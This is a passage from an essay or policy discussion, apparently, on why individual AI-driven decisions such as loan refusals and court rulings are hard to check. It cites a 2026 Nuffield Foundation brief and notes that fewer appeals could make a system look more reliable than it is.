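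This is useful evidence about the model, but the applicant learns almost nothing about herself from it. Unless she is one of the 200, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid. She can still overturn the refusal by showing, for example, that the bank's record of her debt is wrong. To do that, she needs to know what the bank relied on, which she can't learn from the model's average reliability.

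Court rulings are harder still to check, because people may disagree about the right answer even when they know all the facts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) notes that legal data rarely contains "stable ground truth", meaning settled correct answers to compare a system with. Researchers could use a randomised trial of AI-assisted rulings to measure delays, costs or satisfaction, but they would struggle to measure whether the rulings were right.

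Appeals are one of the few sources of evidence about that, though an imperfect one, since higher courts make mistakes and many people who lose unfairly never appeal. If explanations make people less likely to appeal, as the Dublin study suggests, courts may find fewer of the AI's mistakes. The system would then look more reliable even if its rulings were no better.
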